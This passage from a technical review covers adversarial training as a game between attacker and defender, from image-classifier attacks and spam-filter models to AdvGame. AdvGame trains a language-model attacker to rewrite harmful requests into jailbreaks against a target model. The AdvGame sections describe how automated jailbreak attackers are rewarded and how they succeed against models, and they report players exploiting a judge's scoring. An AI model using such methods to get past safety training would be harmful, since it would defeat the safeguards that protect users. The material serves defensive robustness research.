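Attacks on the margin predate this argument for them. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner proposed an attack loss equal to the highest wrong score minus the correct score, which is the largest of the negative margins. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) built AutoAttack partly around a rescaled version of this loss. One of AutoAttack's four components, APGD-T, runs a separate search towards each of nine wrong classes, as BETA does on CIFAR-10.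 Robey and colleagues add the use of the attack in training and a derivation that covers nonlinear networks.

Croce and Hein's tests also show how much the choice of attack loss matters. Across 43 models, average accuracy under a version of PGD with momentum was 54.84% when the attack maximised cross-entropy and 50.42% when it maximised Carlini and Wagner's loss. The search procedure was the same, so the 4.4-point difference comes from the loss.

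Only part of that difference supports Robey and colleagues' argument, because cross-entropy has another weakness. When a classifier is almost certain of the correct label, the gradient of cross-entropy is nearly zero, and rounding can make it exactly zero, which leaves the attack no direction to follow. One such model, by Atzmon and colleagues, kept 79.67% accuracy under a cross-entropy attack but only 40.22% under the full AutoAttack. Croce and Hein found that dividing all of that model's scores by a constant made the cross-entropy attack far more effective, even though it doesn't change any of the model's decisions.

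On the model by Mądry and colleagues, trained with ordinary PGD, accuracy was 44.75% under the cross-entropy attack and 44.28% under APGD-T. The gap is small even though APGD-T also had the advantage of nine searches per image, so the cross-entropy loss caused the attack to fail on very few images.

### What training with BETA achieves

Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to ±8/255. They compared BETA with plain PGD training, TRADES and MART. For each method, they tested the "best" version of the model, which scored highest on a validation set during training, and the "last" version, from the end of training.

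| Training method and attack steps | Clean accuracy, best | PGD-40, best | PGD-40, last | APGD, best | APGD, last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD, 10 | 83.71% | 45.91% | 39.45% | 44.36% | 42.62% |
| TRADES, 10 | 81.64% | 47.76% | 42.92% | 43.34% | 41.33% |
| MART, 10 | 78.80% | 48.41% | 41.55% | 45.00% | 42.90% |
| BETA, 5 | 87.02% | 43.94% | 42.56% | 41.44% | 41.02% |
| BETA, 10 | 85.37% | 45.22% | 45.00% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
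| BETA, 20 | 82.11% | 49.20% | 48.70% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

When the best version of each model is compared, ten-step BETA and ten-step PGD are equally accurate under APGD, though BETA is 1.7 points more accurate on clean images. Twenty-step BETA has the highest robust accuracy in the table, but it leads MART by only 0.27 points under APGD.

The larger difference is in robust overfitting, a common problem in which a model's robust accuracy on test images peaks soon after the first learning-rate cut and then falls as training continues. Under 40-step PGD, the PGD-trained model's accuracy fell 6.5 points from its best version to its last, while the ten-step BETA model's fell 0.2 points. Robey and colleagues conclude that giving the attacker the wrong surrogate causes robust overfitting.

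The table supports a weaker conclusion. Under APGD the PGD-trained model lost only 1.7 points, and its last version scored higher than it did under 40-step PGD. APGD is supposed to be the stronger attack, so the size of the overfitting effect is uncertain, although its direction is the same under both attacks. BETA also differs from PGD in both its loss and its number of searches, running nine instead of one. The comparison lacks a fair control, which would be PGD with nine cross-entropy searches per image. Developers can also avoid most of the damage from robust overfitting by stopping early, which requires little more than a validation set.

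BETA, however, needs much more computation. With ten steps it computes about 90 attack gradients per image, while PGD computes ten. Even five-step BETA computes more gradients than ten-step PGD, and it produced a less robust model. Robey and colleagues acknowledge that their method uses significantly more resources than PGD or TRADES.

BETA does better as a test of trained models. Robey and colleagues ran it for 30 steps on nine of the leading models on RobustBench, and the models' accuracy was 0.03 to 0.17 points higher under BETA than under AutoAttack. BETA was also about five times as fast on average. But APGD-T, also run for 30 steps, equalled or slightly beat BETA on all nine models. BETA's speed therefore seems to come from using one good attack instead of AutoAttack's four, which already include APGD-T.

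### How far the argument reaches

Cross-entropy can be written in terms of the negative margins:

L = log(1 + sum over j ≠ y of exp(M_j))

With two classes there is only one wrong class, so the sum has a single term and L rises whenever M rises. The cross-entropy attacker and the margin attacker then have the same best perturbation, and Robey and colleagues' objection no longer applies. They cite related work by Mianjy and Arora on two-class problems, in which the attacker maximises a "reflected" version of cross-entropy. Any loss that rises with the margin has the same maximiser when there are two classes, so the benefit of a different loss must come from an easier search or better-behaved training.

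With three or more classes, several small terms in the sum can outweigh one large one. In the ten-class example, nine wrong labels that each fall just short of the correct class together produce a larger loss than one wrong label that beats it. But the log of a sum of K − 1 exponentials exceeds the largest exponent by at most log(K − 1), so an exact cross-entropy attacker reaches a margin at most log(K − 1) below that of an exact margin attacker. For ten classes this is 2.2, so an exact cross-entropy attack succeeds on every image where the best margin attack beats the correct class by more than 2.2.

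The limit grows with the number of classes, which suggests that cross-entropy attacks may do worse on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. Croce and Hein's evidence for this is mixed. Switching from a cross-entropy attack to APGD-T lowered accuracy by 2.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.5 on CIFAR-100 for a defence by Hendrycks and colleagues. For a defence by Rice and colleagues, the drop was larger on CIFAR-10 (3.6 points) than on CIFAR-100 (1.6 points).

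BETA also needs more computation as the number of classes K grows, because it runs K − 1 searches per image, which means 99 for CIFAR-100 and 999 for a thousand-class problem. Robey and colleagues tested only CIFAR-10. Croce and Hein keep the computation for their targeted attacks constant by trying only the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the clean image. The same shortcut would make BETA practical for larger problems, but Proposition 1 would no longer strictly apply, since the one class that could beat the correct label might be among those left out.

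### Attackers with aims of their own

Robey and colleagues' attacker is still designed to make the target model fail as often as possible. An older reason for separate losses is that many real attackers want something else. Brückner and Scheffer (2011) point out in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* that a fraudster wants to make money from stolen account details. An email provider wants to catch spam while blocking almost no legitimate messages. These aims conflict, but they are not exact opposites. A filter built for the worst case would have to handle messages that no spammer has a reason to send, such as an advert so heavily disguised that it no longer sells anything.

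In their model, the email provider leads by choosing the parameters θ of a linear filter. The senders follow, after observing the filter, by changing their messages. (A single player stands for all senders, honest and dishonest.) Each side has its own costs:

- The provider pays for classification errors, and can weight some errors more heavily than others. Blocking a business email may cost much more than letting a spam message through.
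- The senders pay when the filter treats their messages in ways they don't want. They also pay for changing a message, in proportion to the squared distance between its old and new features.

The senders' second cost is an auxiliary loss of the kind that μ weights in the attacker's objective. Under Brückner and Scheffer's assumptions, the senders' best response has a simple form:

new features = old features + τθ

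The sender moves each message along the direction of the filter's weights, by an amount τ that differs between messages. τ is larger for messages whose classification matters more to the sender, and smaller when changes are expensive. Before releasing the filter, a provider that knows both factors can work out how spam will change.

Systems with language models as attackers can have separate objectives too, and Paulus and colleagues give their two players separate rewards.

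### When several attacks are equally good

When the losses differ, the way the attacker breaks ties can affect which model the defender chooses. Suppose a spammer facing filter A has two equally profitable ways to rewrite a message, one causing the provider a loss of 1 and the other a loss of 5. Against filter B, the spammer has a single best rewrite, which causes a loss of 3. An optimistic provider assumes the spammer breaks ties in the provider's favour, so it expects a loss of 1 from filter A and chooses A. A pessimistic provider assumes the opposite, so it expects a loss of 5 from A and chooses B.

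Optimism makes sense when the follower has some reason to cooperate, which a spammer doesn't. Brückner and Scheffer accordingly write the provider's problem in the pessimistic form:

min over θ of [ max over the senders' best responses to θ of the provider's cost ]

They then choose assumptions under which the inner maximum has no effect. The senders' loss is convex, and the squared-distance cost makes their whole objective strictly convex, so each message has only one best set of new features. Several different emails may share those features, but the filter gives them all the same output, and the provider's cost is the same for each.

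*Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* drops these assumptions. Its attacker chooses how often each word appears in the messages it generates, and the learner trains on a mixture of real and generated messages. The attacker's loss is the learner's classification loss with the labels swapped, and it includes no penalty for changing a message. The attacker's problem is not convex and can have many solutions.

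The paper uses an example to prove that ties occur, but the two tied settings of the attacker's parameters in that example generate the same message, so the learner's loss is the same for both. Pessimism changes the learner's choice only if tied attacks cause different losses, and the proof doesn't show that they ever do.

The experiments use messages from real spammers and fake reviewers, which makes them a more direct test than attacks on CIFAR-10. One dataset contains 68,338 emails from 1993 to 2007, and the other about 3.2 million Amazon reviews of mobile phones and accessories from 1998 to 2014. The researchers trained on the earliest 2,000 messages in each dataset and tested on later ones, year by year. They compared the pessimistic model with ordinary logistic regression and with Brückner and Scheffer's method, using a score that weights both classes equally.

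On emails up to 2001, the pessimistic model was generally worse than ordinary training. Its advantage appeared in later years, as spam drifted away from the training data. From 2003 on, it beat Brückner and Scheffer's method every year for at least one setting of how much data the attacker may generate. On the Amazon reviews, Brückner and Scheffer's method was better from 2004 to 2006, and the pessimistic model matched or beat it from 2007 on for at least one setting. From 2012 to 2014, the pessimistic model was better for every setting.

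These results are weaker because they hold for "at least one setting", and a provider has to choose the setting before seeing future messages. The smallest amounts of generated data, 5% or 7.5% of the spam or fake reviews in the training set, usually worked best. Performance also depended strongly on the attacker's initial parameters. Starting with parameters that imitated a sample of existing messages was the most reliable choice. Since there is no penalty for changing messages, this starting point probably helps keep the generated messages realistic, as the distance cost does in Brückner and Scheffer's model.

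It's also unclear how much of the improvement comes from pessimism about ties. The new model differs from the old one in its attacker, features, costs and solution method, and the experiments don't include an optimistic version for comparison. The experiments do suggest that a learner can prepare for attackers whose aims it has modelled only roughly, though it loses some accuracy in the early years.

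### An attacker that looks for the wrong thing

Both arguments for separate losses base the attacker's objective on something outside the training procedure. BETA uses the target model's mistakes, and the spam models use a real attacker's goals. Zhang and Xu's adversarial interpolation training also has separate losses, but it bases the attacker's objective on neither.

Its attacker compares the classifier's internal features for a perturbed image with those for another, randomly chosen image. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and does not use the correct label of the image under attack. The method also softens the classifier's training label. In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, half of the label's weight stays on the correct class, and the other half goes in equal parts to every class except the second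 image's.

The original attack takes a single gradient step. Jiang and colleagues replaced this step with their gradient attacker, which they trained on the similarity objective. They trained a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 with each version of the attack. CW here is an attack that uses Carlini and Wagner's loss.

| Test | Original attack | Learned attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean images | 90.43% | 91.65% |
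| PGD, 20 steps | 75.33% | 80.87% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 67.84% | 79.20% |
| CW, 20 steps | 64.79% | 74.88% |
| CW, 100 steps | 61.69% | 73.46% |

These figures are far above the 51.17% that the same kind of attacker reached with the min-max loss under 20-step PGD. One warning sign in the table is that the original version's accuracy fell by 7.5 points when PGD went from 20 to 100 steps, so the shorter attack had clearly not found the worst perturbations.

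Zhang and Xu reported 68.7% robust accuracy for adversarial interpolation training, but Croce and Hein measured 36.45% when they re-evaluated it with AutoAttack. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) later reduced this to 36.21% in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, using an attack that learns which starting directions work against a given model. The model by Mądry and colleagues, trained with the standard min-max loss, kept 44.04% under AutoAttack. Adversarial interpolation training was therefore less robust than the older method it had appeared to beat by more than 20 points.

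The results of AutoAttack's separate attacks show why the earlier tests were misleading. Against Zhang and Xu's model, the cross-entropy attack left 71.40% accuracy. An untargeted attack on rescaled score differences left 49.40%, and the targeted version, which searched towards nine classes separately, left 37.54%. This is strong evidence for Robey and colleagues' advice about attacks, since both the loss and the separate searches made a large difference. Jiang and colleagues' CW test didn't expose the problem because, although it uses a margin loss, it pushes towards whichever wrong class currently scores highest instead of trying each one in turn.

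No AutoAttack result seems to exist for the version with the learned attacker. That version may be more robust than the original, because it held up better under all four attacks that Jiang and colleagues ran. But its 80.87% is about seven points above the best AutoAttack result on RobustBench in April 2026, so the figure more likely comes from a weak test than from a real advance.

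## The third view: two players trained at the same time

In the nested formulation, the target model commits to its parameters first and the attacker responds to them. The alternative is to train both players at once, each against the other's current behaviour, with neither moving first. The goal is then a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player could do better by changing only its own.

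### Who moves first

Suppose a developer can deploy classifier A or classifier B. An attacker can use attack a, which fools only A, or attack b, which fools only B. The table gives the deployed classifier's loss, which the attacker tries to maximise.

| | Attack a | Attack b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier A | 1 | 0 |
| Classifier B | 0 | 1 |

If the developer commits to a classifier first, the attacker picks the matching attack and the loss is 1. If the attacker commits first, the developer picks the other classifier and the loss is 0. When they choose at the same time, no pair of definite choices is stable, because one player can always gain by switching. But if each player chooses by tossing a fair coin, the expected loss is 0.5 whatever the opponent does, so neither can gain by changing strategy.

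Randomising also removes the disadvantage of moving first. A developer who announces the coin toss in advance still loses only 0.5 on average, provided the attacker can't see which classifier will handle a given input. (If every attempt gets a new toss, an attacker who keeps trying will soon succeed.)

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) places the same game inside a small classification problem. Half the data points are at 0 on a line and have the label −1. The other half have the label +1 and are split equally between positions −1 and +1. The attacker may move any point by up to 1. One classifier assigns the label +1 only to points left of −1/2, and the other only to points right of +1/2.

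Both classifiers get every point labelled +1 wrong once the attacker has moved it to 0. For the points that start at 0, the attacker and the classifier play the 2×2 game, since the attacker must move a point left to fool one classifier and right to fool the other. The error rate is therefore 1 if the classifier commits first, 3/4 if both players randomise, and 1/2 if the attacker commits first. The example works only if the choice is restricted to these two classifiers, because a classifier that always answers −1 would be wrong only half the time under any attack.

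### Which equilibria exist

Developers usually deploy one network with fixed weights rather than choosing at random among several. In *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game*, Gao, Liu and Yu (2022) therefore keep the nested game with the target model as leader. They prove that this game has a Stackelberg equilibrium, which consists of a θ with the lowest worst-case loss and a best attack against it. This θ also solves the standard min-max problem of adversarial training.

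The theorem requires only that every parameter lie in a bounded range, that the loss change continuously, and that the attacker be free to choose any allowed perturbation for each image. In outline, the proof is that the worst-case loss then changes continuously with θ, and a continuous function on a closed and bounded set has a minimum. The theorem guarantees that a solution exists, but not that PGD training finds it.

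Gao and colleagues make the stronger claim that if both players use the margin loss (the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score), the equilibrium network has the highest possible robust accuracy for its architecture. This can't be true in general, because a network can lower its average margin loss by becoming more confident on easy inputs while getting others wrong.

For example, take a classifier that predicts a positive label when wx + b is above zero, where w and b lie between −1 and 1. Suppose 60% of the data sit at x = 1 with a positive label, 40% sit at x = 0 with a negative label, and the attacker may move x by 0.1. Setting w = 1 and b = −0.5 classifies everything correctly under attack, with an average margin loss of −0.4. Setting w = b = 1 gives a lower loss, −0.7, but labels every input positive and is wrong 40% of the time. The margin is therefore a poor objective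 for the target model, even though it is a good one for the attacker, which is one reason for Robey and colleagues to keep cross-entropy on the outer level.

Gao and colleagues also compare three orders of play on a finite data set. They state that the equilibrium loss is highest when the target model moves first, lower when the attacker moves first, and lowest when both move simultaneously. In the 2×2 game, however, the loss is lowest when the attacker moves first. The same holds in any zero-sum game where all three versions share the same strategies, because the attacker can't do better by committing to a definite attack than by randomising.

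Meunier and colleagues give the most general result for simultaneous play. They let the classifier be a probability distribution over parameters and let the attacker randomise where it moves each point. For any bounded loss that meets a mild continuity condition, the order of play then makes no difference. The lowest loss the classifier can guarantee equals the highest loss the attacker can guarantee without seeing the classifier, so strategies arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium always exist.

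Using this result means training several networks and the probability of choosing each. On CIFAR-10, Meunier and colleagues trained mixtures of ResNet-18 classifiers against attacks on the whole mixture. The mixtures' robust accuracy was a little over one point higher than that of a single adversarially trained network, with no loss of clean accuracy. But training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four. They ran each configuration only twice and kept the better run, and they say it is hard to draw precise conclusions.

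*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) restricts the problem to a finite set of existing attacks and defences. The resulting table of losses is a larger version of the 2×2 game, and linear programming can find its equilibrium efficiently. But the equilibrium protects only against attacks in the table, so a new attack requires adding a column and solving again.

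### When training by turns fails to settle

Training may never reach an equilibrium even when one exists. If the players in the 2×2 game take turns choosing their best response, play moves from classifier A to attack a, then to classifier B, then to attack b, and back to classifier A. This cycle repeats forever, although in the long run each player uses each option half the time, as in the equilibrium.

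Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) prove in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that adversarial training can cycle in the same way. Their target model is a linear binary classifier, and the attacker may shift each input feature by up to ε. They call a feature non-robust if its average value is at most ε, which lets the attacker move the average to the wrong side of zero.

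Suppose such a feature averages +0.01 for positive examples and −0.01 for negative ones, and ε is 0.02. One cycle of training then goes like this:

1. The classifier gives the feature a positive weight, because it helps to predict the label.
2. The attacker shifts the feature by 0.02 against the label. Positive examples now average −0.01.
3. The classifier trains on the shifted data, where the feature points the wrong way, and gives it a negative weight.
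4. The attacker reverses its shift to exploit the new weight. Positive examples now average +0.03, and the classifier returns to a positive weight.

Balcan and colleagues prove that the weights never converge if there are enough of these features, ε is more than twice their averages, and the training objective penalises large weights strongly enough.

The game nevertheless has a Nash equilibrium, and every equilibrium gives the same classifier, with zero weight on all non-robust features. To keep those weights at zero, the attacker shifts each non-robust feature by exactly its average, 0.01 in the example, which makes the feature useless for prediction. But when the weight is zero, every other shift would cause the same loss, so the attacker has no reason to prefer this one. The choice doesn't matter in a nested min-max problem, but it does in simultaneous play, because the classifier treats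 the current attack as fixed and would start using the feature again if the attacker chose a different shift.

In a test with about 2,000 such features and one robust feature that was right 70% of the time, training by turns gave 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Balcan and colleagues also minimised the worst-case loss directly, which is possible because a linear classifier's worst perturbation has a simple formula, and got 70% on both measures. On handwritten zeros and ones, with perturbations of up to 64/255, direct minimisation reached about 80% robust accuracy after ten rounds, while training by turns reached 20%.

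The failure depends on how fully the classifier adapts before the attacker moves again. With one gradient step per round, the two methods were about equally robust. With two steps, training by turns lost about 10 points of robustness, and with three it lost almost 20. Ordinary adversarial training takes one step per batch of attacks, which may be why it works better than the theorem suggests. Simultaneous training also has to take small steps, or average over the cycle.

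### AdvGame's two objectives

Paulus and colleagues apply simultaneous training to language models with AdvGame, a method that Meta released in December 2025 and that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. AdvGame uses separate networks for the attacker and the target, unlike Self-RedTeam, an earlier zero-sum method in which one model plays both roles. Paulus and colleagues argue that a model able to write harmful attacks when asked can't also be a safe target.

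Write s for the seed request, c for its class (harmful or benign), x for the attacker's rewritten prompt and y for the target model's answer. The two objectives are:

attacker: max over φ of E [ R_att(c, s, x, y) ] − β × KL(attacker, its reference)

target model: max over θ of E [ R_def(c, s, x, y) ] − β × KL(target model, its reference)

R_att and R_def are the attacker's and defender's rewards. The KL divergence measures how far a model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, which here is the model before training. β is 0.1 for both players. Each model improves against the other's current version, and neither objective contains the other's solution as a constraint, so the problem isn't nested.

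For a harmful seed, the best answer is a deflection, which engages with the user and offers safe information on a related subject. The judge scores answers from 0 to 10, and a flat refusal scores between 3 and 5. For a benign seed, the best answer is a helpful one.

A zero-sum attacker would earn a reward whenever the target model's answer was bad. But the scale for harmful seeds puts full compliance and unreadable text in the same band, 0 to 2. The attacker could therefore earn as much by confusing the target model into writing gibberish as by getting it to explain how to build a bomb, and confusing it is probably easier. Gibberish would also count as a failure on a benign seed. AdvGame avoids this by swapping the two criteria:

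| Seed | Target model's reward | Zero-sum attacker's reward | AdvGame attacker's reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | Good deflection | Poor deflection | Compliance |
| Benign | Compliance | Poor compliance | Good deflection |

Gibberish is neither compliance nor a good deflection, so it is no longer rewarded. The argument is convincing, but no ablation changes only this part of the method, so its effect on the results is unknown.

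A separate faithfulness judge stops the attacker from swapping a harmful request for an innocent one. The attacker's instructions define faithfulness differently for harmful and benign seeds. If the seed is harmful, an answer to the new prompt must also answer the seed. If the seed is benign, an answer to the seed must also answer the new prompt. The judges that compare answers are shown the seed but not the new prompt, so the attacker can't influence them through its wording.

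### Learning from comparisons

Language models are better at choosing between two answers than at giving each a consistent score, so AdvGame's main version learns from pairs. A training step works like this:

1. The attacker writes two prompts for each seed.
2. The faithfulness judge checks them. If only one is faithful, it wins the attacker's comparison. If neither is, the seed drops out.
3. The target model writes two answers to each faithful prompt, and a judge picks the better one.
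4. If both prompts are faithful, a judge compares them by looking at the winning answer to each. The attacker thus trains against a slightly better target model than the current one.
5. Both models take a gradient step, the target model on its pairs of answers and the attacker on its pairs of prompts.

The loss comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a winning answer y_w and a losing answer y_l, let p_θ be the target model's probability of an answer and p_ref the reference model's. Define:

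g = log [ p_θ(y_w | x) / p_ref(y_w | x) ] − log [ p_θ(y_l | x) / p_ref(y_l | x) ]

DPO loss = −log σ(βg)

σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss falls as g rises, so training makes the winner more likely relative to the loser than it was under the reference model. DPO assumes that the judge prefers one answer to another with probability σ(difference in their rewards), so it can be trained on the judge's choices without access to the rewards. The attacker's loss has the same form, with prompts in place of answers and the seed in place of the prompt.

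A variant called IPO uses the loss (g − 1/(2β))² instead. With β at 0.1, this loss is smallest when g is 5, so training on a pair stops widening the gap once it reaches 5. A third variant uses scores instead of comparisons and trains with GRPO, which favours attempts that score above their group's average.

In the DPO and IPO versions, the models that write the prompts and answers are running averages of the models in training. Paulus and colleagues give a decay rate of 0.95, which by the usual convention means that each update keeps 95% of the old average and adds 5% of the new weights. (Their written algorithm reverses these proportions, which would leave very little averaging.) They took the idea from Nash-MD, an earlier method that provably converges to an equilibrium in a simplified setting. Nash-MD mixes the current model's output probabilities with a reference model's. Averaging the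 weights instead takes less computation, but the convergence proof doesn't apply to it.

### How the trained models performed

Paulus and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, two fairly small open models, for at most 48 hours or 1,000 steps. The seeds were plain harmful and benign requests from WildJailbreak, a dataset that also contains jailbreaks for testing. The figures below are for the DPO version. The harmful prompts in the middle rows were written in advance, while the attacks in the last four rows target the model under test.

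| Test | Qwen, original | Qwen, AdvGame | Llama, original | Llama, AdvGame |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Usefulness, higher is better* | | | | |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 71.8 | 71.8 | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 29.4 | 30.7 | 28.2 | 26.4 |
| AlpacaEval2 (judged answers) | 29.9 | 27.6 | 29.9 | 32.8 |
| ArenaHard (judged answers) | 55.5 | 61.3 | 33.6 | 41.0 |
| *Benign prompts answered, %* | | | | |
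| WildJailbreak | 100.0 | 94.4 | 98.8 | 69.9 |
| XSTest | 82.4 | 81.2 | 84.4 | 88.0 |
| *Attack success rate, prepared prompts, %* | | | | |
| HarmBench | 31.6 | 4.7 | 25.0 | 7.4 |
| WildJailbreak | 69.6 | 8.5 | 58.6 | 6.4 |
| DAN | 36.3 | 10.3 | 49.3 | 42.0 |
| WildGuardTest | 38.6 | 1.2 | 29.7 | 2.1 |
| *Attack success rate, adaptive attacks, %* | | | | |
| PAIR | 45.0 | 7.2 | 42.5 | 9.1 |
| TAP | 48.8 | 10.0 | 49.0 | 12.8 |
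| GCG | 61.6 | 25.3 | 42.8 | 24.4 |
| AdvGame's attacker, ten tries | 55.6 | 11.3 | 34.4 | 9.7 |

Qwen became much safer with little downside. The results against adaptive attacks matter most, because a model can learn to resist familiar prompts without resisting an attacker who adjusts to it. PAIR and TAP write readable prompts, the kind AdvGame trains against, and their success rates fell by roughly 80% or more. GCG uses the model's gradients to build unreadable strings, and it still succeeded about a quarter of the time.

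The results for Llama are worse. It refused or deflected about 30% of the benign WildJailbreak prompts, which are worded like jailbreaks but contain no harmful request, and it hardly improved at resisting the jailbreaks in the DAN collection. Paulus and colleagues attribute the refusals to Llama's weaker attacker, which may have produced too few harmless but suspicious-looking prompts for the target model to learn from. That is plausible, though they didn't test it by giving Llama a stronger attacker.

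Other defences do better on some measures. LifelongSA also trains an attacker and a target model, but freezes one while it trains the other. HarmBench's prepared attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time against LifelongSA, compared with 7.4% against AdvGame on Llama, but LifelongSA answered only 11.2% of the benign WildJailbreak prompts. Latent adversarial training had attack success rates similar to AdvGame's on HarmBench and WildJailbreak, and a rate of zero on DAN. Its ArenaHard score was 20.7, about half of AdvGame's, although these defences started from the older Llama-3-8B.

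The comparison with LifelongSA comes closest to testing simultaneous training against alternating training, but the two methods also differ in their rewards and training losses. A fair test would keep AdvGame's judges and losses and change only the timing of the updates.

### What the ablations show

Paulus and colleagues changed other parts of the method one at a time on Qwen. The last three rows below show changes to the DPO version.

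| Version | IFBench | ArenaHard | HarmBench attacks | WildJailbreak attacks | DAN attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 30.7 | 61.3 | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| IPO | 29.2 | 64.4 | 4.7% | 7.8% | 13.0% |
| GRPO | 29.3 | 51.5 | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
| Fixed attacker | 29.9 | 61.8 | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores answers separately | 29.2 | 56.3 | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| No averaging | 27.3 | 60.6 | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

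The fixed attacker learned only to write prompts in the right format, not to make them more effective. Training it to do both halved the attack success rate on WildJailbreak but made almost no difference on HarmBench. Even with the fixed attacker, attack success on WildJailbreak fell by 53 points, compared with 61 for full AdvGame. Both benchmarks use prepared prompts, however, and a trained attacker might help more against PAIR or TAP, which the ablation did not test.

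The judge mattered more. In the row for separate scores, the judge rated each answer alone, and the answer with the higher score won. Rewards during training were higher than with direct comparisons, but the final model was less safe and less useful, which suggests that the players had learned to exploit the judge's scoring. A 7-billion-parameter judge also gave higher rewards than the usual 32-billion one, and Paulus and colleagues suspect the same cause. Comparisons also made the GRPO model safer, but noticeably less useful.

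Averaging had the largest effect. AdvGame also returns the averaged models as its final output, so the version without averaging probably lost both steadier opponents during training and a smoother model at the end.

With GRPO, averaging had the opposite effect. Sampling from averaged models raised attack success from 14.9% to 33.6% on HarmBench and from 31.7% to 63.7% on DAN, both higher than the original Qwen's rates. If averaging helped mainly by damping cycles between the two players, it should have helped GRPO as well. The benefit seems to depend on the learning method, and GRPO may need samples from the current model.

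GRPO's ranking also depends on the model. On Llama it had the lowest attack success rates of the three versions, 1.7% on HarmBench and 0.3% on DAN, but it answered only 45.6% of the benign WildJailbreak prompts and scored 20.7 on ArenaHard. On Qwen, the target model was slightly better when the attacker didn't reason before writing, and judging prompts by the winning answers also helped slightly.

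### Does the equilibrium explain the results?

Paulus and colleagues argue that their method has a unique equilibrium. They treat each model as a table with separate, freely adjustable output probabilities for every input, and let the target model's ideal answer depend on the seed as well as the prompt. In the IPO version, each model plays against a rival copy of itself, and each of these games has one equilibrium by a standard minimax theorem.

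With such a table, the target model can solve its problem separately for each prompt. In the DPO version, the best probability of answer y is:

p∗(y | c, s, x) ∝ p_ref(y | x) × exp( R_def(c, s, x, y) / β )

The target model's best strategy does not depend on the attacker's parameters φ, because the best answer to a prompt is the same whether the attacker writes that prompt often or almost never. We can therefore compute the target model's whole strategy without knowing anything about the attacker, and the attacker can then choose the prompts that do best against it. The result is an equilibrium in which the target model has no reason to adapt to the attacker.

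So a fixed attacker would lead to the same ideal target model as a trained one, provided it wrote every relevant prompt at least occasionally and training continued for long enough. Real training is far from this ideal. AdvGame trains on at most 1,000 batches of 32, and all prompts share the same parameters θ, so a change that improves one answer can spoil another. The attacker matters because it determines which prompts the target model trains on. The better WildJailbreak result with a trained attacker is evidence that it supplies more useful training data, whether or not the two models came near an equilibrium.

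The actual target model also sees only the prompt, not the seed. If the same prompt could come from a harmful or a benign seed, the best answer would depend on how often the attacker used it for each, and φ would matter again. Perfect faithfulness rules out such prompts. An answer to the benign seed would also have to answer the prompt, and therefore the harmful seed, so the supposedly benign request would itself produce harmful information. A real judge makes mistakes, so some prompts will remain ambiguous.

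Even in the ideal table, the equilibrium need not be the best outcome for a target model that can commit first. Suppose the attacker can write two prompts. The target model's best answer to prompt 1 gives it a reward of 5 and the attacker 2, while its best answer to prompt 2 gives it 1 and the attacker 3. At the equilibrium, the attacker uses prompt 2 and the target model gets 1. If the target model instead commits to an answer to prompt 1 that gives both players 4, the attacker switches to prompt 1 and the target model gets 4. In a zero-sum game, committing this way could never help, because raising the attacker's reward for a prompt would lower the target model's reward by the same amount. With separate rewards it can help, but only if the target model takes the attacker's reaction into account, which AdvGame's updates don't do.

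## Must the target model's update allow for the attacker's response?

AdvGame and PGD training both update θ as if the attack would stay the same. The update could instead account for how the attacker would respond to the new θ. This takes extra computation, which is justified only where it changes the result.

### The two parts of the outer gradient

Let F(θ, φ) be the outer objective and φ∗(θ) the attacker's best answer to θ. The target model wants to minimise F(θ, φ∗(θ)), in which θ appears twice. The chain rule therefore gives a gradient with two parts:

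dF/dθ = ∂F/∂θ + (dφ∗/dθ)ᵀ ∂F/∂φ

The direct term, ∂F/∂θ, is the effect on F of changing θ while the attacker is held fixed. The remaining term, the response gradient, is the product of dφ∗/dθ, the rate at which the attacker's response changes with θ, and ∂F/∂φ, the rate at which F changes with φ.

A small example shows the difference. Let θ and φ be single numbers. The clean loss is ½(θ − 1)², so without attacks the best θ would be 1. The attack loss is ½(θ − φ)², which the attacker raises by moving φ away from θ, but the attacker also pays a penalty of (μ/2)φ² for moving away from zero. With λ = 1 and μ = 2, the problem is:

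outer: min over θ of ½(θ − 1)² + ½(θ − φ∗(θ))²

inner: φ∗(θ) = argmax over φ of ½(θ − φ)² − φ²

The derivative of the inner objective with respect to φ is −θ − φ, which is zero at the attacker's best response, φ = −θ.

Suppose the players take turns and the target model's update ignores the attacker's response. If θ starts at 1, the attacker responds with φ = −1. The best θ against that is 0, the attacker responds with φ = 0, and the best θ is then 0.5. The next values of θ are 0.25, 0.375 and 0.3125, and the sequence converges to 1/3, where the direct term, 3θ − 1, is zero. The pair θ = 1/3 and φ = −1/3 is also a Nash equilibrium, so training both players at once in small steps converges to the same point.

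Since dφ∗/dθ = −1 and ∂F/∂φ = −2θ, the response gradient is their product, 2θ. Including it gives a full gradient of 5θ − 1, which is zero at θ = 0.2.

| Target model's update | θ | Attacker's answer | Clean loss | Attack loss | Outer loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores the response | 0.333 | −0.333 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
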